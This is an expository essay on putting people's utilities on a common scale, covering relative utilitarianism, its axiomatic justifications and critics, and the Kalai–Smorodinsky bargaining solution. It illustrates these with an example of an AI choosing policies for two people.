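# Using each person's best and worst attainable outcomes to put utilities on a common scale

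## Why utilities need a common scale

Utility normalization means rescaling the numbers that represent different people's preferences so that it makes sense to add them or to weigh one person's against another's. Welfare economists, bargaining theorists and moral philosophers have all proposed methods, each of which relies on an anchor, an outcome or statistic that fixes a person's scale. The anchor may be the best outcome the person could get, the worst, what the person falls back on if a group cannot agree, or the spread of the person's utility over all the options. Research on aligning AI with human values also faces this problem, because a system that serves many people needs some way of trading off what they want. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes how that research has moved from a single human teacher to large groups and even whole societies.

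### From gambles to numbers

A ranking does not show how far apart its items are. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam might think Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these three holidays to explain a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The person considers a lottery between the best and worst holidays, with the odds varied until they would just as soon have the lottery as the middle holiday. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

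Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this kind exists exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: for any three ranked lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

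Real people break the last condition. In a well-known case due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, so the theory is an idealization. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges a more basic assumption, dominant in AI alignment, that preferences adequately represent human values. Normalization takes that assumption for granted.

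The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best holidays was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function u′ equals 4·u + 1. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any constant b and any a greater than zero. This is because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the change rescales every lottery's expected utility in the same way and keeps the lotteries in the same order. The constant b moves the zero and the multiplier a changes the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

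Differences in utility are meaningful within one person's scale. As the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, moving from A to A′ raises a person's utility by more than moving from B to B′ exactly when the person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Anyone can observe such a choice. But no lottery offered to Ana alone shows how a difference on her scale compares with a difference on Ben's. Two people could make identical choices, sharing the ranking of the three holidays and even the 3/4, although one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other would merely find it the least bad option.

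### Ana, Ben and three policies

In the example used throughout, an AI can act for Ana and Ben by following one of three policies, P, Q or R. A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation it might meet, or the probability that it takes each possible action. A policy's utility to a person is that person's expected utility from its results.

| | P | Q | R | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
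| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The fallback is what happens if Ana and Ben reach no agreement (say, the AI stays switched off). It is worth 0 to each of them and is not one of the options. The numbers represent choices between gambles, as just described. Ana is indifferent between Q and a lottery with a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R, and Ben is indifferent between Q and a coin toss between P and R.

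The AI can also randomize, as the parties can in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the founding paper of bargaining theory. Mixing two options in suitable proportions can reach any point on the straight line between them. So the feasible set, meaning all the combinations of utilities the AI can bring about, is a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 10), with Ana's utility first in each pair. A coin toss between P and R gives (5, 5), which is no better for Ben than Q and worse for Ana.

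Two other points, both outside the triangle, matter below. The ideal point lists the highest utility each person could attain separately. Here it is (10, 10), which no policy achieves because Ana gets her 10 only under P and Ben gets his only under R. The disagreement point lists the utility each person gets without an agreement, here (0, 0). In this example, each person's worst option is worth the same to them as no agreement, so it doesn't matter which one sets the bottom of the scale, but in general the choice can make a large difference.

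The utilities add up to 10 for P, 11 for Q and 10 for R, so Q wins. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, they become 0, 50 and 100, the totals become 10, 56 and 100, and R wins. Ben still ranks R above Q above P, and Q is still exactly halfway between the other two, so he would make the same choices between gambles as before. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10 instead, P wins. Q has the highest total only when the multiplier on Ben's original utilities is between 0.8 and 1.2, which is a narrow range given that any positive multiplier represents his preferences equally well. Randomizing between policies doesn't solve the problem, because a lottery's total is an average of the totals of the policies in it.

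Alamdari and colleagues raise the same objection to adding up reward functions, the scores that represent each person's values in their model of an AI's environment. Doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total without changing which policy is best for that person. Observing people's behavior can't determine which scale to use either, because reward functions that differ only in their zero point and unit lead to the same behavior.

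Summing utilities is still appealing, largely because of a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 and Karni and Weymark (2024) restate in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. Suppose every individual's preferences and the group's own ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the group prefers one option to another whenever someone prefers it and no one prefers the other. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, and their size depends on which of the equally valid utility functions represents each person, so choosing weights is the same problem as choosing units. With Ben's inflated numbers, for example, a weight of one tenth on Ben makes Q the best option again.

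Moving the zero of Ben's scale doesn't change which option has the highest total. Adding 100 to each of his original utilities raises every option's total by the same amount, to 110, 111 and 110, so Q still has the highest. Harsanyi makes the general point that a utilitarian sum requires comparable differences in utility but not comparable levels. John Rawls's maximin principle, in its utility-based version, does compare levels, because it picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. With 100 added to Ben's utilities, Ana is worse off than Ben whatever the AI does, so maximin picks P, the option that is best for her.

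Rules that compare people's gains also need a zero, because a gain has to be measured from some starting point. Nash's rule picks the option with the largest product of gains. Measured from the fallback, the products are 0 for P, 30 for Q and 0 for R, and Q also beats every lottery. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 turns the 30 into 300 and changes nothing else, so this rule works without a common unit. But the choice of zero can change the result. If 100 is added to Ben's utilities and the raw utilities are multiplied, the products become 1,000, 630 and 0, and the rule picks P. Nash avoids this by giving the outcome of no cooperation the value zero for both parties, and notes that each person's unit remains free. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. This rule also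 measures gains from the disagreement point, but it uses the ideal point as well.

### What the scale is for

People propose a common scale for different purposes, and an objection that rules it out for one purpose may not matter for another.

Some writers want to discover how strongly people really care. Harsanyi regards this as a question of fact that comes up in everyday life, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. In Harsanyi's formal version, one function, the same for everybody, determines a person's utility from their circumstances and a list of psychological characteristics shaped by upbringing, genes and experience. Anyone who knew that function could compare Ana with Ben directly. Nobody knows it, and Harsanyi expects serious errors, especially in comparing people from different cultures, but holds that a comparison can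 be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure devotees of a very esoteric abstract art really get from it. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

If the aim is to discover how people's utilities compare, a scaling rule is a hypothesis and may be false. Suppose the three policies would affect Ben's life almost equally, while Ana's health depends on the choice. Range normalization, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, would then treat Ben's small stake as equal to Ana's large one. More data on how the two choose between gambles would not reveal the error. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark make a related objection to reading Harsanyi's theorem as a proof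 of utilitarianism. As Karni and Weymark explain, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions restrict only how a person ranks lotteries, and a curved transformation of the utility function represents that ranking just as well. Showing that the untransformed function measures how much the person stands to gain or lose requires a further argument.

Others want to give people equal influence over the decision, whatever their inner lives are like. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* develops this as a "principle of equal say", mainly for weighing rival moral theories against each other, though the mathematics is the same for people. Karni and Weymark, who use the scale from 0 to 1, acknowledge that it rests on a value judgment that people should be treated as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not. They cite the economist Lionel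 Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, Ben gets the same say as Ana, despite his trifling stakes, because he is a person.

Giving each person an equal say still leaves open what to equalize. Sen doubted in 1970 that the 0-to-1 scale was especially fair, since it would be just as symmetric to put each person's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. In the example, Sen's alternative divides Ana's numbers by 16 and Ben's by 15, while range normalization divides both by 10. Q wins either way, but under Sen's scale Ben's preferences count for slightly more than Ana's, unit for unit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the 0-to-1 rule is the only possible way to compare utilities that merely represent strength of preference. That is hard to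 accept, because there are workable alternatives, including Sen's.

The most modest purpose of a common scale is to provide a convention that everyone can compute and is willing to use, without claiming that it measures strength of feeling or is just. The convention's effect depends on the rule applied afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues rescale everyone's utilities so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This doesn't change the outcome, because the voting methods they then use depend only on the order in which each person ranks the policies. If the utilities were added up instead, the rescaling could decide which policy wins. A convention also has to be practical, and an AI makes that difficult.

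We can read Ana's best and worst options from the table, but a real system has too many policies to list. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the AI might face. With two possible actions in each of 100 situations, there are more than 10^30 policies that do not randomize, far too many to ask Ana about each. Her best and worst therefore have to come from a search over policies, which can miss them. If the search overlooked P, it would put the top of Ana's scale at 6.

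## Relative utilitarianism

Suppose for now that the search succeeds, so that we know each person's best and worst options. The most direct way to use them is to apply range normalization to every utility u, with the formula

(u − worst) / (best − worst)

and add up the resulting scores. The option with the highest total wins. The rule goes by the name that Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, used for it, but the idea is older. The economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, according to Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, who add that writers have criticized it almost as often as they have proposed it.

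| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Q wins, and no lottery over the three policies does better. The arbitrary zero and unit no longer matter. If we replace Ben's u with a·u + b, the b cancels in the subtractions and the a cancels in the division, so his inflated utilities of 0, 50 and 100 become 0, 0.5 and 1 again. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, this rule weights each person by 1 divided by the distance between their best and worst utilities. The formula is undefined for someone indifferent among all the options, because that distance is zero. The theorems below leave such people out, which does little harm, since they have no stake in the decision.

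### Why impartiality leads to equal weights

Karni and Weymark interpret the scores in terms of gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes. The person's score for an option is the chance of the best outcome at which they find the gamble exactly as good as the option. Ana's score of 0.6 for Q means that she finds Q exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of P, her best outcome, and a 40% chance of her worst.

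The difference between two scores then measures how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Ana's preference for P over Q has a strength of 0.4, because moving from Q to P is worth as much to her as a 40-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. Ben's preference for Q over P has a strength of 0.5. Karni and Weymark also describe this number as the amount of probability a person would give up to have the option they prefer.

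The impartiality axiom applies when one person prefers p to q, another prefers q to p, and everybody else is indifferent. If the two opposing preferences are equally strong, the axiom requires the group to be indifferent between p and q.

Ana and Ben must have equal weights. Ana prefers P to R with a strength of 1, and Ben prefers R to P with a strength of 1, so the group must be indifferent between P and R. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks options by a weighted sum of the two people's scores. The sum for P is Ana's weight, and the sum for R is Ben's, so the two weights must be equal for the group to be indifferent.

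In a larger group, other people would usually care about the choice between P and R too, and then the axiom wouldn't apply to it. Karni and Weymark therefore assume that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everybody else is indifferent. Such a pair exists for Ben. Compare Q with a lottery that has a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R. Ana's expected utility is 6 either way, but Ben's is 5 with Q and 4 with the lottery. The proof takes any two people, say Ana and Ben again, and builds a conflict that concerns nobody else:

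1. Take a pair of lotteries that matters only to Ana and another pair that matters only to Ben.
2. If one person's preference is stronger, mix some of that person's worse lottery into their better one until the two preferences are equally strong.
3. Let p be a coin toss between Ana's better lottery and Ben's worse one, and let q be a coin toss between Ana's worse lottery and Ben's better one.

Ana now prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Ben prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent between the two. Impartiality then makes the group indifferent, which is possible only if Ana and Ben have the same weight. The same argument applies to any two people, so all the weights are equal.

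Karni and Weymark derive equal weights using only the preferences that people actually have. Their result corrects a 1998 claim by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that deriving equal weights requires a further assumption about what the group would prefer if people's preferences were different, for example if Ana and Ben swapped theirs.

However, the theorem doesn't justify the scale from 0 to 1, because the proof would also work with any other way of fixing each person's zero and unit. If "equally strong" meant an equal difference on Sen's scale, where the utilities of all the options add up to 1, the same steps would lead to adding up utilities on Sen's scale. Impartiality explains why the weights should be equal once we have a measure of strength, but the measure needs a separate justification.

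Karni and Weymark ask why one shouldn't take the square root of one person's strength of preference and the cube of another's, since the resulting scales would still run from 0 to 1. They answer that a difference in probability is a natural measure, that it makes the utility of a lottery easy to calculate, and that two equal and opposite claims remain equal when the options are mixed with each other. They call all three arguments contentious and do not claim that their axioms make a compelling case for using the rule in collective decisions.

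### Other routes to the rule

Karni and Weymark work with one finite set of outcomes and one list of preferences. Most of the other theorems keep the options fixed but are about how the group's ranking should change as people's preferences change. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) traces this approach to Arrow and adds a new theorem that uses it.

Arrow's independence condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. But we can't tell how strongly Ana prefers P to Q without a third option, such as R. Dhillon and Mertens start from the argument that any comparison of strength based on preferences must therefore violate the condition. They weaken Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting the group's ranking respond to changes in how strongly people prefer one option to another, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only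 rule that satisfies the weaker axioms. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that their theorem applies to a general but fixed set of alternatives, and that adding or deleting options can change the rule's result even when those options are worse for everyone than some alternative.

Relative utilitarianism still satisfies independence for options that Dhillon and Mertens call redundant. An option is redundant if everybody finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. Suppose the AI could follow a fourth policy, S, that Ana and Ben both consider equivalent to a coin toss between P and R. S would give each of them a utility of 5, which the AI could already bring about by tossing the coin, so there is little reason for S to affect the decision.

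Redundant options also matter in Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, who start from the choices of a social planner. Suppose the planner is indifferent between two lotteries that only Ana and Ben disagree about. The planner's indifference reveals a rate of exchange, namely how much of Ben's chance of his best outcome the planner would give up to raise Ana's chance of hers. Harsanyi's theorem allows this rate to depend on anything. The planner might discount people with supposedly bad taste, or favor people with unusual preferences in order to protect minorities. Börgers and Choo add three axioms that remove this freedom:

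- Separability: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This excludes extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same if someone changes their mind only about a redundant option, and the option remains redundant.
- Anonymity: the planner treats people symmetrically.

Invariance is a stronger condition than it looks. We can turn any set of preferences into any other by changing the utility of one option at a time, always keeping some other option at 0 and another at 1. If none of these steps affects a person's weight, then the weight can't depend on that person's preferences, and a planner can't give someone less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight the same.

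The theorem needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it does not cover Ana, Ben and their three policies. Börgers and Choo say that the factor of six is there for purely mathematical reasons, and they don't find it unreasonable to assume many options, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. They also stress that their approach is descriptive, so we could use the axioms to show that a planner already behaves like a relative utilitarian, but not that the planner ought to. They also explain that Dhillon and Mertens need to assume continuity because, without it, a person's weight could depend on how many other people have the same preferences.

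Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the options instead. The options are ways of dividing a bundle of resources, which can vary in size. The key axiom is that people agree that giving everything to one person would be equally bad, whoever that person is. From this and other axioms, Segal derives a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by the most utility they could get from society's resources. In the example, P and R resemble dictatorships by Ana and Ben, and both score 1, less than the compromise Q. The axiom makes sense for goods that one person could keep entirely, but it's hard to apply to something like a speed limit, which nobody can have all of.

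Amrita Dhillon published another derivation in 1998, but its proof contains errors. The derivation, which grew out of the working paper *Extended paretian rules and relative utilitarianism*, requires that combining people's preferences within subgroups, and then combining the subgroups, gives the same result as combining everyone's preferences at once. Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to one of the results in the derivation, and they do not know whether anyone can repair it. Their own theorem uses very similar axioms but a different proof.

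All these theorems assume that people agree on how likely each outcome is, but Ana and Ben might disagree about what a policy would lead to. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the rule to such cases. The group averages people's probabilities, rescales their utilities to the same range, and adds the utilities up.

### Is one person's best worth as much as another's?

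Relative utilitarianism counts the gap between Ana's best and worst options as equal to the gap between Ben's. Most defenders present this as fair, but in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), Daniel Hausman tried to derive it without any premise about fairness. Grilo (2026) posted an AI-written summary of the paper, and Hausman reportedly considers the summary accurate.

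Hausman takes literally the idea that utility only represents preference. If Ana gets the outcome she ranks highest, nothing could satisfy her preferences better, and the same is true of Ben if he gets his. Anyone who still thinks Ben is worse off than Ana must be considering something besides preferences, such as how happy he feels. The same reasoning applies to their lowest-ranked outcomes, which don't satisfy their preferences at all. Each person's choices between gambles then place every other outcome between these two ends. The argument works only if preferences have a top and a bottom. If someone's utilities had no upper or lower limit, every outcome would be infinitely far from both ends of the scale.

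The scale in this argument covers everything a person has ever conceived of, whereas the table above uses only the AI's three policies. This difference can change the decision. Suppose Ana can imagine an outcome worth 40 on her original scale, while Ben can't imagine anything better than R, and neither can imagine anything worse than their worst policy. Ana's scores for P, Q and R become 0.25, 0.15 and 0, Ben's stay the same, and the totals are 0.25, 0.65 and 1. R wins because Ana can imagine an outcome much better than any of the policies. According to Grilo's summary, Hausman concedes that the rule leaves people who are good at imagining bliss worse off.

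Hausman did not want anyone to use the rule, because he thought its results were morally implausible. He concluded that a person's well-being can't simply consist in satisfying their preferences. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, notes that the argument supports the 0-to-1 scale only if utility means preference satisfaction, which Hausman does not think is the notion that matters morally. Weintraub, in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contends that Hausman fails to show that no other comparison is possible.

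Sen objected, 25 years before Hausman's paper, that other scales are just as symmetric. His objection concerned fairness and seems right, but the invariance axiom does give a reason to prefer the 0-to-1 scale to Sen's alternative. If we add the redundant policy S, Sen's scale divides Ana's utilities by 21 instead of 16, and Ben's by 20 instead of 15. Ben's advantage in weight falls from about 6.7% to 5%, although the AI can't do anything new for either person. The 0-to-1 scale doesn't change, because S is nobody's best or worst option. This reason concerns only consistency and is not evidence about whether Ana and Ben care equally.

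People often don't care equally about what is at stake. Fleurbaey and Zuber take an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over a single dollar. If winning the dollar is the best available outcome for each of them and not winning it is the worst, relative utilitarianism treats the dollar as equally important to both. In the discussion under Grilo's summary, one commenter objected that moving a bacterium from its worst to its best state would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

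Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, describes two people who have both got their best option. One is quite happy and the other is depressed, but under the rule they count as equally well off. Sevilla points out that anyone who replies that a person's best option could never leave them depressed is relying on a fact about how choices relate to feelings, whereas the rule was attractive because it seemed to require no knowledge of anyone's feelings.

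Defenders of the rule accept that a person who is easily pleased can have as much influence as one who cares intensely. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that John Isbell in 1959 and Segal in 2000 proposed that society should, as a matter of fairness, treat the best option as equivalent for everyone, without assuming that it means the same thing to everyone. List likens comparing people's utilities to translation, where the evidence may fit several incompatible translations of what a speaker means, and long-standing conventions settle which one people use. Similarly, choices alone don't fix how Ana's utility compares with Ben's, but a society can settle the matter non-arbitrarily if it gives certain states a moral significance. Treating everyone's best options as equal to each other, and everyone's worst options likewise, would be one such decision.

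The objection about intensity therefore doesn't rule out using the 0-to-1 scale to give people an equal say. However, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that variance normalization is a more plausible account of an equal say.

Fleurbaey and Zuber raise a different worry, about people who differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose consumption can range from 0 to 100. A risk-neutral person has utility x/100 at consumption x, and a more cautious person has utility √(x/100), so both scales run from 0 to 1. An extra unit of consumption adds more to the cautious person's utility below 25, and more to the risk-neutral person's above 25. The switching point depends on the shapes of the curves, so the rule favors cautious people in some cases and disfavors them in others, without any clear principle. The cautious person also has higher utility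 at every level between the extremes (0.5 against 0.25 at a consumption of 25), as if caution made people better off. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this backwards, since people usually think of risk aversion as a burden. They suggest instead setting the scales so that, at a poverty line, everyone has the same utility and gains the same amount from a little extra consumption.

### What normalization is good for, and what happens when resources grow

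Computer scientists who study voting and fair division often normalize utilities without much argument. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons for doing so:

- The result no longer depends on the scale of anyone's utilities.
- The scores show what fraction of their greatest possible utility each person gets.
- Letting each voter spread one unit of utility over the options is like giving everyone one vote.
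- In some settings, a utility can stand for how certain a person is to like something.
- Nobody can take over the decision by reporting enormous utilities.
- Researchers can prove that a method always achieves some fraction of the highest possible total, which is hardly ever possible if utilities have no limit.
- Such a proof also implies a guarantee that involves no comparison between people.

Aziz considers the last reason neglected. A coin toss between P and R gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each on the 0-to-1 scale, for a total of 1. The highest possible total is 1.1. If some policy gave both of them more than 0.55, its total would exceed 1.1, which is impossible. So no policy can improve on the coin toss by more than 10% for both people. This remains true if we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, because percentages don't depend on the unit. Anyone who objects to comparing utilities can still accept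 this guarantee.

Most of these reasons support some common scale, but not the 0-to-1 scale in particular. Sen's scale also removes the arbitrary units and stops people from winning by inflating their numbers. Letting voters spread one unit over the options is closer to Sen's rule than to range normalization. The guarantee about percentages would also hold if we came equally close to the highest total in some other set of units. Normalization also doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation, since people can still misreport where an option lies between their best and worst.

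In fair division, researchers usually make each person's values for all the items add up to 1. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, this is the same as range normalization, because getting everything scores 1 and getting nothing scores 0. Aziz, citing work by Balázs Sziklai and Erel Segal-Halevi, warns that choosing the highest normalized total is incompatible with resource monotonicity, the principle that nobody should end up worse off when there is more to share.

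The utilities in the running example could come from dividing a piano and a bicycle. Ana values the piano at 6 and the bicycle at 4, and Ben values each at 5. P gives both items to Ana, R gives both to Ben, and Q gives Ana the piano and Ben the bicycle. Suppose a telescope becomes available, which Ana values at 5 and Ben doesn't want at all. Ana's best outcome rises from 10 to 15, so on the 0-to-1 scale the piano's value to her falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while Ben still values it at 0.5. The highest total, about 1.33, now comes from giving Ben the piano and the bicycle and Ana only the telescope. If Ana kept the piano and also got the telescope, the total would be about 1.23. Segal's weights would produce the same result, since they also depend on what a person could get from having every item. Ana's utility on her original scale drops from 6 to 5, although the AI could have given her the telescope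 and left everything else as it was.

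## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain over the fallback. Under this solution, the telescope would have raised Ana's utility from about 5.5 to 9.4 and Ben's from about 5.5 to 6.3.

With Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, the solution is the furthest feasible point along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In the original example, without the telescope, the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and leaves the feasible set on the edge between Q and R. So the AI follows Q with probability q and R otherwise. This gives Ana an expected utility of 6q and Ben 10 − 5q, which are equal when q is 10/11. Each then gets 60/11, or about 5.45, which is 54.5% of their ideal.

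In general, if a person's fallback is worth d to them and the most they could get is m, the solution is the efficient option at which

(u − d) / (m − d)

is the same for both people. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, he gets 54.5 out of 100, and the AI still follows Q with probability 10/11.

According to Roth (1979), *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Howard Raiffa proposed the rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle a dispute. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky derived it from axioms in 1975.

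The ideal point needs a more careful definition when someone prefers the fallback to some of the options. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, counts only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. Suppose the fallback were worth 4 to Ben and still 0 to Ana. Ben would then reject P, and the most Ana could get while leaving him with 4 would be 6.8, from a lottery with a 20% chance of P and an 80% chance of Q. The solution would give Ana 3.50 and Ben 7.09, which is 51.4% of each person's largest possible gain. A variant that Kalai and Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1978 also counts options that the other person would reject. Under that variant, Ana's ideal would stay at 10, and she would get 4.19 and Ben 6.51. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, defends the narrower definition, arguing that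 measuring Ana's sacrifice from an outcome Ben would never accept would make it look artificially large. Relative utilitarianism, which takes its zero from each person's worst option, would pick Q whatever the fallback was worth.

### Four axioms

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two people, only one rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: no feasible option is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
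- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's utilities leaves the problem exactly as it was, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utilities doesn't change which option the rule picks.
- Individual monotonicity: if new options become available, but the fallback and the other person's highest attainable utility stay the same, a person doesn't end up worse off.

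Nash's solution, the option with the largest product of gains, satisfies the first three axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with monotonicity.

Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 3*, sets out the proof in full. It takes any rule that satisfies the four axioms and shows that the rule must pick the point on the line. In the example, the steps are as follows:

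1. Rescale both people's utilities so that the fallback is 0 and the highest attainable utility is 1. P becomes (1, 0), Q becomes (0.6, 0.5) and R becomes (0, 1). The point on the line, K, is about (0.545, 0.545). By scale invariance, this doesn't affect which option the rule picks.
2. Shrink the feasible set to the four-sided figure with corners at the fallback, P, K and R. Swapping Ana and Ben leaves this figure as it was, so symmetry requires equal utilities. K is the only efficient point with equal utilities, so the rule picks K.
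3. Restore the full feasible set. It contains the smaller one, and the most that each person can get is still 1. By monotonicity, neither Ana nor Ben can now get less than 0.545.
4. In the full set, nobody can get more than 0.545 without the other getting less. The rule must therefore pick K here as well.

The second step requires (1, 0) and (0, 1) to be feasible. They might not be if, for example, Ana's best option were also quite good for Ben. Demuynck therefore adds outcomes in which people throw away some of their utility. Adding these outcomes doesn't move the ideal point or make any efficient option inefficient, so by monotonicity and efficiency it can't change what the rule picks.

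The third step compares two problems with the same ideal point. Roth points out that the theorem needs monotonicity only for such pairs. This weaker condition, called restricted monotonicity, matters for larger groups.

Scale invariance and symmetry together have the same effect here as range normalization has in relative utilitarianism. Once we have rescaled both people's utilities, Ana's 1 and Ben's 1 are interchangeable by symmetry. The objection about intensity therefore applies to this rule too, although the proof doesn't explicitly compare one person's utility with another's.

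### What monotonicity adds

*Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) summarizes Kalai and Smorodinsky's own example of how Nash's solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both people, and the AI can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and any lottery over them. Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). Then a new option becomes available that is worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben.

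The new option improves Ben's prospects in the sense that, for any utility Ana gets, the most he can get is at least as high as before. For instance, if Ana gets 0.75, Ben can now get 0.775. But the new option has the largest product, so Nash's solution moves there and Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 0.77.

Not everyone will think that Ben has a serious complaint. He loses 0.05 under Nash's solution, while Ana gains 0.25. Relative utilitarianism would also pick the new option, because its total of 1.7 is the highest available. Protecting Ben reduces the total to about 1.54. Monotonicity appeals most to someone who thinks that a person shouldn't be made worse off by an improvement in the group's options.

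The telescope is an easier case because it leaves Ben's highest attainable utility unchanged. Individual monotonicity therefore guarantees that Ana doesn't lose, whereas she did under relative utilitarianism.

However, the axiom doesn't protect Ben when Ana's ideal rises. Suppose the AI in the original example could follow another policy, worth 20 to Ana and 0 to Ben. The ideal point would move to (20, 10), and the solution would be a coin toss between the new policy and R. Ana's utility would be 10, but Ben's would fall from 5.45 to 5.

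A stronger axiom would forbid any loss when options are added. According to Kıbrıs, giving both people equal gains satisfies it, but that rule depends on the units of their utilities. Bigelow and Anbarci (1993), in *Non-dictatorial, Pareto-monotonic, cooperative bargaining*, found that if we also require scale invariance, rule out clearly wasteful outcomes, and leave nobody below the fallback, the only rules left maximize one person's utility and keep the other from falling below the fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids both dictatorship and a common unit, but in exchange it lets Ben lose when Ana's ideal rises.

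### Three or more people

For larger groups, the line to the ideal point can miss every reasonable agreement. Roth's example adds a third person, Cleo, and has two policies. The first is worth 0 to Ana and 1 each to Ben and Cleo, and the second is worth 0 to Ben and 1 each to Ana and Cleo. The fallback is worth 0 to everyone. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), but any mixture of these policies and the fallback gives Cleo as much as Ana and Ben combined. All three can get the same fraction of their maximum only if they all get 0, so the rule picks the fallback. A coin toss between the policies would give Ana and Ben 0.5 each and Cleo 1.

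Roth proved that no other rule can combine efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity for three or more people. In this example, every efficient choice gives Cleo 1. If the feasible set grows so that each person can get anything from 0 to 1, as long as the total is at most 2, the ideal point stays at (1, 1, 1), so monotonicity requires Cleo to keep her 1. But the larger set is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each person 2/3.

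*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows that dropping symmetry doesn't help. We can see why by putting Ana or Ben in Cleo's place in the smaller problem. Monotonicity would then require giving each of the three 1 in the larger problem, where only 2 is available in total.

The usual repair starts by restating the rule to pick the option whose smallest fraction is as large as possible, instead of requiring equal fractions. For two people who can discard utility, the point on the line always satisfies this rule. In Roth's example, the restated rule picks the coin toss, which gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, because no mixture has a smallest fraction above 0.5.

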